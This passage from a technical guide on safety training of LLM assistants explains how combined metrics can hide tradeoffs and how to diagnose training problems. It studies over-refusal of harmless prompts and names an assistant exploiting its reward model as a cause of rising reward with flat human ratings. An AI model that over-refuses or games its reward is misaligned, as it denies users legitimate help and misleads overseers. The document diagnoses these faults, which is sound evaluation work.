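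Röttger and colleagues suspect that words such as "killing" appeared mostly in dangerous contexts in Llama 2's safety data. This could skew both the assistant's fine-tuning and the safety reward model. To separate these effects, Meta would need to run the same harmless prompts on the checkpoint from each training stage, with no system prompt, and then repeat the reinforcement learning stage with a different rule for combining the helpfulness and safety scores.

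### Two metrics that can mislead

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* averages helpfulness only over responses that its grader marked safe. This keeps a dangerous answer from earning credit for being useful, but it means that two models may be scored on different prompts. Suppose two models answer the same 100 prompts:

| Prompts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 easy ones | Safe, helpfulness 4 | Safe, helpfulness 4 |
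| 40 difficult ones | Unsafe | Safe, helpfulness 2 |
| Average helpfulness of safe responses | 4.0 | 3.2 |

Model B is just as helpful on the easy prompts and much safer on the difficult ones, but its average is lower because that average includes the difficult prompts. A developer can compare the models on the 60 prompts that both answered safely, where they tie, and report the unsafe-response rates next to that result. People can also judge which of the two responses to each prompt is better overall, as OpenAI's reviewers did.

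Averages over several tests can go wrong in the same way. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) warns that its script averages whichever results are present, so a missing test changes what the average measures.

A single score for both errors causes a different problem. Mu and colleagues summarise their results with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of responses that aren't unsafe and the share of harmless prompts that the assistant doesn't refuse. These are their automatic test results for two of the assistants:

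| Training | Not unsafe | Not over-refusing | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 87.0% | 97.8% | 92.1% |
| With human safety data | 99.0% | 84.4% | 91.1% |

The F1 scores are only a point apart, although one assistant is far too permissive and the other far too cautious. Mu and colleagues also publish the separate rates, so readers can see the difference between the two.

*Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) uses a combined error rate for XSTest that weights the rate of refusing harmless prompts by 250/450 and the rate of fully complying with harmful ones by 200/450. An assistant that refuses 90 harmless prompts and makes no other mistakes scores 20%, the same as one that fully complies with 90 harmful prompts and never refuses a harmless one. The weights come from the number of harmless and harmful prompts in the test and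 don't account for how serious each error is.

Measuring refusals of malicious requests separately from over-refusals shows when a model improves on one and worsens on the other, which a combined score could show as no change. For example, Anthropic reports in its Claude Sonnet 5 system card that on cyber-related coding tests the model refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refuses more.

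### From symptom to cause

Most bad results have more than one possible cause. The table lists the most likely cause of each result and a way to check for it without another training run.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant refuses harmless prompts | The safety model overrates refusals, or harmless prompts have the wrong tag | Score an answer and a refusal for each refused prompt, and look for similar prompts among the tagged ones |
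| Harmful answers to untagged prompts | The tags missed dangerous prompts, and the gate missed the answers | Have people label recent responses to untagged prompts, then measure how many unsafe ones the gate catches |
| Bare refusals everywhere | The reward gives too little credit for useful safe answers, or the training data has too few badly rated refusals | Compute the full reward for a bare refusal and a safe partial answer to the same prompt |
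| Reward rises but human ratings stay flat | The assistant is exploiting a reward model | Score old and new responses with a reward model trained on separate data |
| One score dominates the gradient | The two scores have different spreads within each prompt | Measure each weighted score's spread within prompts and its correlation with the final advantage |

For any kind of over-refusal, it makes sense to begin by removing the system prompt, which takes minutes. If the refusals remain, the developer can test the checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning. If that checkpoint refuses 11% of harmless prompts and the finished assistant refuses 12%, the problem started in fine-tuning, and the data from that stage is the first thing to inspect, though changing the combination rule might still help. If the rate instead rose from 3% to 12%, the more likely cause is the reward or the mix of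 prompts in reinforcement learning.

If the assistant gives bare refusals, the developer also needs to check whether it ever writes a safe partial answer during training. Reinforcement learning can't reinforce partial answers that the assistant never produces, even if the reward ranks them first. In that case, adding fine-tuning examples of such answers would help more than adding a new rule.

The reward can also rise while human ratings stay flat because of a harmless mismatch between prompts. The total may be rising only because the safety score is improving on tagged prompts, while people are rating responses to ordinary ones. Plotting each score separately for each type of prompt would show whether this is happening. If the reward is rising on the same kind of prompts that people are rating, exploitation is the better explanation, and the developer can look for patterns such as longer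 answers or more lists.

Measuring the spread of each score over a whole batch can mislead about which score dominates. Suppose the helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 4 over the batch but only 0.5 among responses to the same prompt, because most of the variation is between prompts. The safety scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each prompt. GRPO compares only responses to the same prompt, so safety dominates, even though helpfulness appears to when measured over the batch. If the two scores are uncorrelated and have equal weights, the final advantage has a correlation of about 0.89 with safety and 0.45 with helpfulness.
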